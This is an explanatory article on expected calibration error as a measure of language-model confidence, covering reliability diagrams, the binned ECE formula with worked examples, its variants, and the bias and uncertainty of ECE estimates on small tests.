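# Expected calibration error as a measure of language-model confidence, and what the reported GPT-4 calibration gaps show

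## What it means for confidence to be calibrated

Calibration is the agreement between a person's or system's confidence in a set of answers and how often those answers are right. Suppose two question-answering systems each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right. The first attaches a confidence of 99% to every answer. The second attaches 99% to 800 answers, of which 792 are right, and 54% to the other 200, of which 108 are right. A user with time to check 200 answers is much better off with the second system, because its 200 low-confidence answers contain 92 of its 100 mistakes. The first system's confidence is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help the user choose which to check, and 200 picked at random would contain about 20 mistakes.

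*Confidence* here means a number from 0 to 1, or the same number as a percentage, offered as the probability that an answer is correct. *Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct. A system is calibrated when, of the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct, and this holds for every p that it uses:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual example of an image classifier, which should be correct on 80% of a set of inputs if it is 80% confident on them. The second system above meets this standard at both of the confidence levels it uses, but the first does not, because only 90% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence are correct.

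A system is overconfident when its mean confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. The first system is overconfident by 9 percentage points. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, describes a person who assigns a probability of 0.8 to many statements. The person is calibrated at that level if 80% of the statements are true, overconfident if 70% are true, and underconfident if 95% are true. A language model's confidence can be taken from the probability it assigns to the text of an answer or from a percentage it writes when asked, among other ways, and these values may differ.

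### Reading a reliability diagram

The standard way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which psychologists call a calibration curve. In the method Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, the researcher collects many answers with their confidences, sorts them into bins by confidence (0.60 to 0.69, for example), and calculates the proportion correct in each bin. The researcher then plots that proportion on the vertical axis against the bin's mean confidence on the horizontal axis. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal.

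A point below the diagonal means the answers in that bin were right less often than their confidence implied. *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a Met Office guide to seasonal weather forecasts, shows an example in which unusually high temperatures occurred about 55% of the time when their forecast probability was 65%. A point above the diagonal means the answers were right more often than their confidence implied, such as 95% correct at a confidence of 0.80.

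On a plot of accuracy against confidence, a point's vertical distance from the diagonal shows how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) plotted two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. Where GPT-4's average confidence was 0.96, its answers were correct 93% of the time, which puts the point just under the diagonal. At a similar confidence, GPT-3.5 was correct only 55% of the time, so its confidence was a much worse estimate of how often it was right.

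When a chart shows only the confidence in a chosen answer, overconfidence always appears as points below the diagonal. In a chart of rain forecasts, it can also appear above the diagonal, because a 10% chance of rain is a confident forecast of dry weather. Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduce 4,138 rain forecasts, published by Root in 1962, in which the low probabilities were too low and the high ones too high. The points at the low end therefore lie above the diagonal and indicate overconfidence that it would stay dry. The same applies to charts that plot a model's probability for every option of a multiple-choice question.

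The chart can also mislead because a point looks the same whether its bin holds five answers or five thousand. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because one also has to know how often the forecaster used each part of the scale. The Met Office publishes a second chart to show how often each part was used.

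### What calibrated confidence is for

People want calibrated confidence because it helps them decide whether to use an answer, check it, or pass the question to someone else. Suppose that using a wrong answer costs $10 and having a person check an answer costs $1. If p is the probability that the answer is right, using it unchecked costs $10 × (1 − p) on average, so checking is worthwhile only when p is below 0.9. This rule depends on the stated confidence matching how often the answers are right. If answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right only 70% of the time, a user who follows the rule accepts them all unchecked, at an average cost of $3 each, when a check would have cost $1.

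Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, likewise argue that users of language models in advisory roles can adjust their reliance on a recommendation only if the model conveys when it is dependable. The model can also apply the threshold itself and decline to answer. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use a model's confidence to decide whether it should respond. Their method provides statistical guarantees on how often the model responds and how often its responses are correct, and they report that 75% of the answers it gives are correct.

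Ordinary tests do little to reward calibration. The two systems at the start of this section would get the same mark on an exam that counts only right answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most of the main evaluations of language models penalise expressions of uncertainty, including "I don't know", and that this helps explain why confident falsehoods persist through the later stages of training.

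Users can sometimes correct for poor calibration. If events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance reliably happen 20% of the time, a user who knows this can read "30%" as 20%. The Met Office suggests using its diagrams for approximate corrections of this kind. However, the correction requires a record of past forecasts and assumes that the pattern will persist. *DiCal* (2026), which proposes a method for improving language-model calibration, cautions that better calibration may itself lead users to trust outputs that are still wrong.

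### A property of many answers

Calibration can be judged only over many answers. If a person gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and it proves false, the 0.7 may still have been right, since three in ten such statements should be false. But in an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, a person gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, so something is wrong with the assessments.

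Nakkiran and colleagues stress that the definition of calibration depends crucially on the distribution of questions, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete unless it names the test. Within a test, overconfidence on some questions can also cancel out underconfidence on others. In a 1960 experiment by Clarke, described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, five listeners identified words through noise and rated their confidence. All five looked well calibrated when their results were averaged over the words, but they tended to be overconfident on individual words that were hard to hear and underconfident on clear ones. This was an early instance of what researchers now call the hard-easy effect.

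A badly chosen set of questions can make good calibration impossible. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention "deceptive" questions, which most people get wrong while feeling sure, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. A short test that includes several of these will make almost anyone look overconfident.

### From weather forecasts to language models

The idea comes from meteorology. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer of Western Australia, proposed that every weather prediction carry a number showing how certain the forecaster was, and he reported on 1,951 predictions of his own. Those he had marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, those of "normal probability" 93.8%, and the "doubtful" ones 78.7%. Later forecasters used percentages and did not always do as well. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained on only half of the occasions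 when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more.

Practice seems to have helped weather forecasters become well calibrated. The US weather service began including probabilities of rain in its public forecasts in 1965. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that, in the year from April 1967, forecast probabilities for the period immediately ahead differed from observed frequencies by an average of only 0.03. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, also concluded that weather forecasters can produce reliable probabilities.

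Statisticians still quote the definition in Dawid (1982), *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. A forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30% occur, and likewise for other probabilities. Dawid added that calibration alone does not make forecasts good. A forecaster who announces the long-term frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but his forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Similarly, the first system at the start of this section could become perfectly calibrated on those questions by relabelling all its answers 90%, but it would still not flag any doubtful answers.

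Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. This holds even on a selection of days, provided that whoever selects them does not know what will happen on them. Yet in practice good calibration is rare, and no realistic forecaster would be so sure of it. Dawid took this as a reason to doubt the theory of rational belief from which the result follows. The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a published comment, accepted the theorem but not that conclusion, because no finite run of outcomes can contradict a claim about an infinite one. Either way, checking a forecaster's calibration requires comparing the forecasts with what happened.

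Psychologists have also tested the calibration of ordinary people. In a typical item, from *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, participants answer "Which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal?" and then give the probability that their answer is correct. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people without practice in forecasting were generally poorly calibrated and, on most tasks, overconfident. Psychology graduate students who answered 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge got 76% right on each set, and they were no better calibrated in their own field.

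One of these studies is especially useful for thinking about language models because it separates knowledge from calibration. In 1962 Oskamp asked people to judge from personality-test profiles whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases. After training in accuracy, one group's share of correct judgements rose from 67% to 73%, while its mean confidence stayed at 0.78. After training in calibration, another group's mean confidence fell from 0.78 to 0.74, while its accuracy stayed at 68%. Both groups ended up better calibrated, though only the first became more accurate. Oskamp measured calibration as the average absolute difference between confidence and proportion correct, weighted by the number of responses at each confidence level. This is essentially what machine-learning researchers now call expected calibration error.

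### The models, the test and three comparisons

Developers build a modern language model in two stages, and the distinction matters for its calibration. The first stage produces a *base model*, trained only to predict the next piece of text in a document. The second, *post-training*, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's responses and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes both stages for GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced.

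Much of the evidence on calibration comes from one exam, MMLU, which *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced. It has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. The format suits calibration studies because each answer is a single letter, so researchers can read the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D directly as confidence.

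Writers on GPT-4 and related models speak of a calibration "gap" in three different senses.

- **GPT-4 before and after post-training.** Here the questions stay the same and the version of the model changes. OpenAI called the base model "highly calibrated" on part of MMLU and reported that post-training reduced its calibration.
- **GPT-4 against people, experts included.** Here the answerer changes, and each side's confidence is set against its own accuracy. Both can do badly: Steyvers and Peters report that language models and humans both tend towards overconfidence on the same task.
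- **A model's confidence against its users' confidence in it.** Here the answers stay the same and two parties judge them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) made this comparison with GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 (a Google model) and GPT-4o, a later relative of GPT-4.

The size of one gap does not determine the size of another. Users can trust a perfectly calibrated model far too much, and a model whose calibration worsened during post-training may still be better calibrated than the people it is compared with.

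## How expected calibration error is computed

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces a reliability diagram to one number. It is the average vertical distance between the diagram's points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each point's bin. An ECE of 0 means that confidence and accuracy match in every bin. An ECE of 0.10, which some papers write as 10%, means that they differ by 10 percentage points on average.

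### The ideal quantity

For a calibrated model, the difference between P(correct | confidence) and the confidence itself is zero at every level. A natural way to measure how far a model departs from this is to take the difference at each level, ignore its sign, and average:

E[ |P(correct | confidence) − confidence| ]

Here P(correct | confidence) is the share of answers at a given confidence that would be right in an unlimited sample. The absolute value bars remove the sign, so confidence that is 5 points too high or 5 points too low counts as 0.05. E is the average over the confidences the model gives, so a level used for half of the answers gets half the weight.

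No finite test can give this quantity exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1. A model may give a confidence of 0.9312 to only one answer, so the observed accuracy at that confidence is either 1 or 0. If researchers treated every answer as its own group, even a perfectly calibrated model would appear miscalibrated. Of its answers with confidence near 0.9, nine in ten would be right, with a gap of 0.1, and one in ten would be wrong, with a gap of 0.9. The average gap would be 0.18, when the true gap is zero. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidences.

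### The binned estimate

The usual estimate, which most papers simply call ECE, is a sum over M bins:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|, for m = 1 to M

- N is the number of answers in the test.
- B_m is the set of answers whose confidence falls in bin m, and n_m is the number of answers in that set.
- acc(B_m) is the proportion of those answers that are correct.
- conf(B_m) is their mean confidence.

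Calculating expected calibration error requires only a confidence for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is correct (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M intervals of equal width, usually 10 or 15.
2. Put each answer in the bin that contains its confidence.
3. For each bin, calculate the accuracy and the mean confidence, and take the absolute difference.
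4. Multiply that difference by the bin's share of all answers, n_m / N.
5. Add up the results.

Empty bins add nothing to the error. On four-option questions, the lowest bins are always empty if the confidence is the model's highest probability, because four probabilities that sum to 1 can't all be below 0.25.

Papers differ in how they treat the edges of bins. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) includes each bin's upper edge, so with ten bins a confidence of exactly 0.80 goes in the same bin as 0.75, not 0.85. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten equal bins for confidences below 1 and an eleventh for answers on which a model reports complete certainty. These details matter most when a model states its confidence in round numbers, because many answers then fall exactly on an edge.

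The binned sum approximates the ideal quantity as a row of rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Guo and colleagues show that, as the number of answers grows, the binned sum approaches a sum of such rectangles, in which each bin's gap is multiplied by the probability that an answer falls in the bin. The accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of answers and the choice of bins.

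### Where the measure comes from

Oskamp's 1962 measure was essentially the same as ECE, but the present name came from Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht at the University of Pittsburgh. Their 2014 paper, *Binary Classifier Calibration*, introduced ECE with ten bins, though later papers usually credit their 2015 conference paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. They needed a way to score methods that correct the probabilities of an existing classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. On one simulated data set, a classifier put 99% of cases in the right class but had an ECE of 0.14. Their own correction reduced the ECE to 0.00, to two decimal places, and left the accuracy at 99%.

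Their classifiers had only two classes, positive and negative. In their version of the formula, conf is the mean predicted probability that a case is positive, and the fraction of cases that are positive replaces accuracy, which is how often the model's chosen answer is right. Weather forecasters check probabilities of rain the same way.

Guo and colleagues made ECE standard for neural networks, which often choose among many classes. For each input, they kept only the network's highest class probability and checked whether that class was correct. They used 15 bins of equal width. Most of the image and text classifiers they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%, and the more accurate classifiers did not always have a lower ECE. On a test with 100 classes of small images, an old five-layer network got 45% of the images wrong and had an ECE of 4.9%, while a 110-layer network got 28% wrong and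 had an ECE of 16.5%.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence. With ten bins of equal width, each level falls in its own bin.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 (underconfident) | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 (overconfident) | 0.30 | 0.015 |
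| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 (overconfident) | 0.50 | 0.075 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.10. Three quarters of that comes from the answers at 0.95 confidence, which are the most numerous and have the largest gap.

Without the weights, a bin with two answers would count as much as a bin with two thousand, and the three gaps would add up to 0.25. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this unweighted sum the "calibration error" and explains that researchers prefer ECE because the number of answers varies from bin to bin.

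The same calculation is easier to follow with counts of correct answers. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) show in *Beyond ECE* that one can subtract the number of correct answers the confidences imply in each bin from the actual number, ignore the sign, add up the results and divide by N. Twenty answers at 0.55 imply 11 correct answers, and the model got 12, 1 too many. Thirty at 0.75 imply 22.5, and it got 21, 1.5 too few. Fifty at 0.95 imply 47.5, and it got 40, 7.5 too few. The sum is 1 + 1.5 + 7.5 = 10, and dividing by N = 100 gives 0.10, as before.

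### ECE and overall overconfidence

Overconfidence is calculated from the same three numbers, keeping their signs. They sum to 1 − 1.5 − 7.5 = −8, so the model got 8 fewer answers right than its confidences imply, or 0.08 per answer. Subtracting the accuracy, 0.73, from the mean confidence, 0.81, gives the same result.

This is smaller than the ECE because the extra correct answer at 0.55 cancels part of the shortfall elsewhere. In ECE nothing cancels between bins, because each difference loses its sign before the addition. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so for any set of answers and any choice of bins:

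ECE ≥ |mean confidence − accuracy|

The two sides are equal when all nonzero gaps are in the same direction. Suppose the model had got 10 of the 20 answers at 0.55 right instead of 12. That is 1 fewer than the expected 11, so all three bins would be overconfident. Accuracy would be 0.71 and overconfidence 0.10. The ECE would still be 0.10, because a surplus of 1 and a shortfall of 1 contribute the same amount.

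The inequality is useful when a paper gives only averages. If a model's mean confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 70%, its ECE is at least 0.20, however the researchers draw the bins. If a paper gives only an ECE of 0.20, the model's mean confidence is within 20 points of its accuracy, but could be above or below it. A model that assigns 0.75 confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0.10 whether it gets 65% or 85% right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* notes that an ECE above zero can also come from a mixture of overconfidence and underconfidence.

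For this reason Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately from ECE. In one of their tests, they gave a model a person's sex and an age the person had reached, and asked it to guess the age at death. The model also stated its confidence that the guess was within a set number of years of the truth. They scored each guess by its actual probability of being that close, which they calculated from US life tables. The following results are for four models from 2024 and 2025.

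| Model | Mean confidence | Mean score | Difference | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | −0.1 points | 0.029 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | −4.2 points | 0.063 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | +5.3 points | 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | +18.5 points | 0.185 |

GPT-o3's mean confidence almost equals its mean score, but its ECE is not zero, so it must have been too confident in some bins and not confident enough in others. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE equals the difference between its mean confidence and its mean score, so it was overconfident in practically every bin. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o have fairly similar ECEs, though on average Claude Sonnet 4 was underconfident and GPT-4o overconfident.

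### Variants with similar names

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) observe in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that the original definition of ECE did not settle how to draw the bins or how to handle more than two classes. Researchers have since made different choices, and many call the result ECE or just "calibration error".

**Top-answer and per-option ECE.** Top-answer ECE, the version that Guo and colleagues used, uses only the model's confidence in its chosen answer. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) calls it by the more exact name "Top-Label Equal-Width Binning". Per-option ECE uses the probability of every option and compares it with how often options at that probability are correct. If a model assigns 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 to the four options of a question, top-answer ECE uses only the 0.70, while per-option ECE uses all four numbers.

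Top-answer ECE and per-option ECE can differ greatly on the same answers. For example, say the 100 questions above have four options each, and the model always divides its remaining probability evenly among the three options it did not choose. The chosen options are still off by 10 correct answers in total. Of the 300 other options, 60 have a probability of 0.15, which implies 9 correct options, and 8 are correct. The other 240 have probabilities below 0.10 and share a bin. Their probabilities imply 10 correct options, and 19 are correct. The total is 10 + 1 + 9 = 20, but there are now 400 probabilities, so per-option ECE is 20 / 400 = 0.05. This is half the top-answer ECE, even though the model's answers and confidences are the same, and the difference matters when interpreting the figure OpenAI published for GPT-4.

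Per-option ECE also cannot measure overall overconfidence. The four probabilities for each question average 0.25, and exactly one option in four is correct, so average confidence always equals average accuracy.

Checking the confidence assigned to every option is useful when the less likely ones matter, as in Nixon and colleagues' example of a doctor who cares about the second or third most likely disease. They also recommend calculating the error separately for each class and then averaging, so that errors in different classes can't cancel. On ImageNet, a photo-classification test with 1,000 classes, one network's ECE was 0.067 when they pooled the classes and 0.224 when they calculated it separately for each class and averaged the results.

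**Equal-width and equal-count bins.** Equal-width bins each cover the same range of confidence. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers, so they are narrow where the model's confidences are close together and wide where they are spread out. Nixon and colleagues favour equal-count bins because neural networks tend to be very confident, so one or two equal-width bins may account for most of the ECE.

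With two equal-count bins, the 50 answers at 0.95 fill the upper bin and the other 50 fill the lower one. The lower bin's mean confidence of 0.67 is close to its accuracy of 0.66 because the underconfidence at 0.55 cancels most of the overconfidence at 0.75. ECE is then 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.08, the smallest value possible under the inequality.

*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls the equal-count version adaptive expected calibration error. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images, also uses equal-count bins, 15 of them, but calls the result expected calibration error. Readers therefore have to check the method section to know which kind of bins a reported figure uses.

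**Maximum calibration error** is the largest gap in any bin, however few answers the bin holds. In the example it is 0.15. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues introduced it together with ECE. It suits high-risk uses, where a small average gap could hide a large one at a particular level of confidence. It can be many times larger than ECE. One network that Guo and colleagues trained to read house numbers had an ECE of 0.44% and a maximum calibration error of 19%. The network read 98% of the numbers correctly, so the bin with the largest gap probably held very few of them. Guo and colleagues warn that the measure seems very sensitive to the choice of bins and is less suitable for small tests.

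**Root-mean-square calibration error.** Here the researcher squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n_m / N) · (acc(B_m) − conf(B_m))² )

For the 100 answers, this is the square root of 0.20 × 0.05² + 0.30 × 0.05² + 0.50 × 0.15² = 0.0125, or about 0.11. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the answers at 0.95 account for 90% of the sum under the square root, compared with 75% of the ECE. Papers often call this the L2 version and ordinary ECE the L1 version. Nixon and colleagues recommend L2, partly because, in most of their tests, measures that used it agreed better on which models were best calibrated. The two figures are not interchangeable, and one paper may report 0.11 and another 0.10 for identical results.

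Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2019), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, prove that for the same answers and bins, the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy is at most the ECE, which is at most the root-mean-square error, which is at most the maximum error. In the example, these values are 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.15. Their paper defines "overconfidence" differently, as a model's mean confidence on the answers it gets wrong. By that definition, the model in the example has an overconfidence of 0.76, and even a perfectly calibrated model has some overconfidence whenever it makes mistakes.

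## How reliable an estimate is with limited data

An ECE calculated from a test estimates the calibration error a model would have over an unlimited supply of similar questions. On a small test it is usually too high, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy count as error. It can also be too low when overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out.

### Why a calibrated model looks miscalibrated

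Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers in one bin, all with a confidence of 0.70. On average 14 will be right, but exactly 14 will be right in only about 19% of such tests. If 12 or 16 are right, the gap is 0.10. Gaps in opposite directions would cancel over many tests if their signs were kept, but ECE ignores the signs, so every deviation adds to the error. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, point out that the usual estimate therefore overstates the bins' calibration error, and that the amount may differ from model to model.

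The size of the effect follows from the standard deviation of a proportion. If each of the n answers in a bin has a probability p of being right, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Its deviations from p roughly follow a normal distribution, and the average absolute deviation in a normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. For a perfectly calibrated model, then:

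expected gap in a bin ≈ √(2/π) · √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 answers divided equally among ten bins, each bin holds 20. If the accuracy in each bin is near 0.7, its standard deviation is √(0.21/20) = 0.102 and the expected gap is 0.08. ECE is the weighted average of the ten gaps, so chance alone makes it about 0.08. An exact binomial calculation gives 0.080, so the approximation works even for bins this small. With 20,000 answers, each bin holds 2,000 and chance alone gives an ECE of about 0.008.

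Halving the chance error in ECE takes four times as many answers. Doubling the number of bins increases it by about 40%, because each bin then holds half as many answers. Bins near certainty contribute less. At an accuracy of 0.95, the expected gap for a bin of 20 answers is 0.04. Two equally well-calibrated sources can have very different ECEs if one answered 200 questions and the other 20,000. This matters when comparing models with people, who usually answer far fewer questions.

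The bias shrinks as the true error grows. Suppose each of the 20 answers still has a 0.7 chance of being right, but the model's confidence is 0.80. The true gap is 0.10, and the observed gap averages about 0.12. At a confidence of 0.90, the true gap is 0.20 and the observed gap also averages about 0.20, because the observed accuracy rarely exceeds the confidence. A small test therefore understates the difference between well-calibrated and poorly calibrated models, because it inflates the measured error mainly for the well-calibrated ones.

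Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias using artificial models whose true error was known. They created these models by fitting smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers, then simulated many tests and compared the estimated errors with the true ones. The estimates used the root-mean-square version of the error and 15 bins. With 200 answers, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed. With 5,000 answers, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated model could still be off by 2 percentage points.

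### How wide bins hide error

Using fewer bins reduces chance error, but a wide bin can hide miscalibration. Nixon and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which a model gives a confidence of 0.52 to 450 answers, all wrong, and 0.58 to 550 answers, all right. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 answers fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. Their mean confidence is 0.553 and their accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003.

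With the same answers and confidences, moving every bin edge by 0.05 puts one edge at 0.55. The 450 wrong answers are then in one bin with a gap of 0.52, and the 550 right ones are in another with a gap of 0.42. The ECE is 0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.42 = 0.465.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a binned error is never larger than the exact error. They also show that for any choice of bins there are cases where the binned error is zero and the exact error is at least 0.49. To test this in practice, they took a photo classifier that was right 64% of the time, applied a standard correction to its confidences, and measured the error on 25,000 images. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins. Finer bins gave higher values, and they concluded that the real error was at least twice as large. Finer bins also hold fewer images, so part of such a rise can be chance error unless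 the researcher corrects for it.

No number of bins suits every test. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number that gives the least biased estimate increases with the number of answers, and also depends on the model's confidences and on its true calibration, which the researcher does not know.

### What changes when researchers change the bins

The choice of calibration measure can decide which method looks best. Nixon and colleagues applied eight methods of correcting confidence to the same image classifier and ranked the results with 32 variants of calibration error. The variants differed in the type of bins, whether they squared the gaps, and which probabilities they counted. Six of the eight methods came first on at least one variant.

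They also varied only the number of bins, from 10 to 50, and measured how consistent the ranking of the methods was. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was 0.59 for equal-count bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins. The ranking was more stable with equal-count bins, but even then it often changed with the number of bins.

Roelofs and colleagues also favour equal-count bins, which had less bias than equal-width bins on all three image datasets they used. Image classifiers are so confident that equal-width bins leave only a few answers in each of the lower bins, which makes chance error there large.

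*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) reports that GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 to 45.7% of its answers on the MMLU validation set. Ten equal-count bins should each hold 10% of the answers, but no bin edge can separate answers with identical confidence. Software that splits them among several bins anyway adds chance error for no benefit. It is better to keep them in one bin, because opposite errors can cancel when a bin mixes confidences such as 0.52 and 0.58, but not when all its answers have the same confidence.

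### Subtracting the bias

For squared gaps the correction is simple. Over many tests, the average squared gap in a bin equals the true squared gap plus p(1 − p)/n, the variance of the observed accuracy. Meteorologists therefore subtract an estimate of that variance, a method that Bröcker and, separately, Ferro and Fricker published in 2012:

corrected squared gap = (acc − conf)² − acc(1 − acc)/(n − 1)

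If 12 of 20 answers given at 0.70 confidence are right, the squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.6 × 0.4/19 = 0.0126. Subtracting the correction leaves −0.0026, which means the gap is smaller than chance alone would typically produce. The researcher keeps negative values when averaging over the bins, so that they offset bins where chance made the gap too large. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of answers the corrected estimate needs grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than with the number of bins itself, as it does for the uncorrected estimate.

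Absolute gaps have no such formula, so for ordinary ECE Kumar and colleagues estimate the bias by simulation:

1. Calculate the ECE in the usual way.
2. For each bin, draw a new accuracy at random from a normal distribution centred on the observed accuracy, with variance acc(1 − acc)/n.
3. Calculate the ECE again with the new accuracies. Repeat this many times and take the average.
4. Subtract the original ECE from that average. The difference is the estimated bias.
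5. Subtract the estimated bias from the original ECE.

The method was tested on photographs by drawing small samples from a set of 47,000 and comparing the estimates with the binned ECE of the whole set. The corrected estimates were much closer to that value than the uncorrected ones, especially with small samples or many bins.

They describe the method as a heuristic, and it does not remove all the bias. For a perfectly calibrated model, the simulated accuracies contain chance error from both the test and the simulation. This makes the simulated ECE about √2 times the original on average, so the correction removes only about 41% of the original ECE. In the example with 200 answers, it would lower the average ECE from 0.08 to about 0.05, although the true value is zero.

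Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data instead. Their method starts with two bins containing equal numbers of predictions and keeps adding bins as long as accuracy does not fall from one bin to the next. It assumes that a model's true accuracy never falls as its confidence rises, so any fall between bins must be due to chance. In their simulations of realistic classifiers, the method had less bias than the corrected squared estimate, but the corrected estimate did better for perfectly calibrated models. They also used the method to choose among three ways of correcting the confidences of ten classifiers. Its choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error for seven classifiers, compared with three for standard ECE.

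### Intervals and tests

A confidence interval shows how much an estimate might vary from one test to another. Many researchers calculate it with the bootstrap, which treats the test as a stand-in for all the questions it could have included. They draw N answers at random from the N in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculate the ECE. After 1,000 repetitions, the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the recalculated ECEs is a 90% interval.

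This simple version is flawed when the true error is small, because each resample adds chance error to what the test already contained. For the perfectly calibrated model with 200 answers, the ECE averages 0.08 in the original tests and about 0.12 in the resamples, so the whole interval may lie above the true value of zero. Kumar and colleagues take only the variance from the resamples and use it to set an upper limit around the corrected estimate.

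*A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calculates a confidence interval from a formula instead of by resampling. The formula uses a corrected estimate of the squared error, with an adjustment for estimates near zero. For large samples, the interval contains the true value as often as its confidence level implies. It is shorter than the interval from a competing method that splits the test into parts.

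A researcher can also ask directly whether an ECE is larger than chance would produce:

1. Keep the model's confidences as they are.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong at random, with a probability of being right equal to its confidence. These simulated results come from a perfectly calibrated model.
3. Calculate the ECE with the same bins, and repeat 1,000 times.
4. Compare the real ECE with the simulated ones. If it is higher than 95% of them, perfect calibration is an unlikely explanation.

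In the example with 200 answers, about 5% of the simulated ECE values would be above 0.11, so an observed ECE of 0.10 would be no evidence of miscalibration. With 20,000 answers, the threshold would be about 0.011, and an ECE of 0.10 would be overwhelming evidence.

A test with few answers can also fail to detect serious miscalibration. Roelofs and colleagues simulated models with different true errors and counted how often a test of this kind missed them. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. A test with very many answers will reject perfect calibration even when the error is too small to matter, so the size of the error and its interval are more useful than whether the test rejects.

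### Measures that do not jump

Exact ECE has a further problem that more data does not solve. It is discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change in a model's confidences can change the ECE by a large amount. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and half of its answers are right, so its ECE is zero. If the confidence of each wrong answer falls to 0.499 and that of each right answer rises to 0.501, the ECE jumps to 0.499, because all the answers at 0.499 are wrong and all those at 0.501 are right.

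Binning does not remove the problem. The ECE is 0 with an odd number of equal-width bins, because 0.5 lies in the middle of a bin, but about 0.5 with an even number, because 0.5 is then a bin edge.

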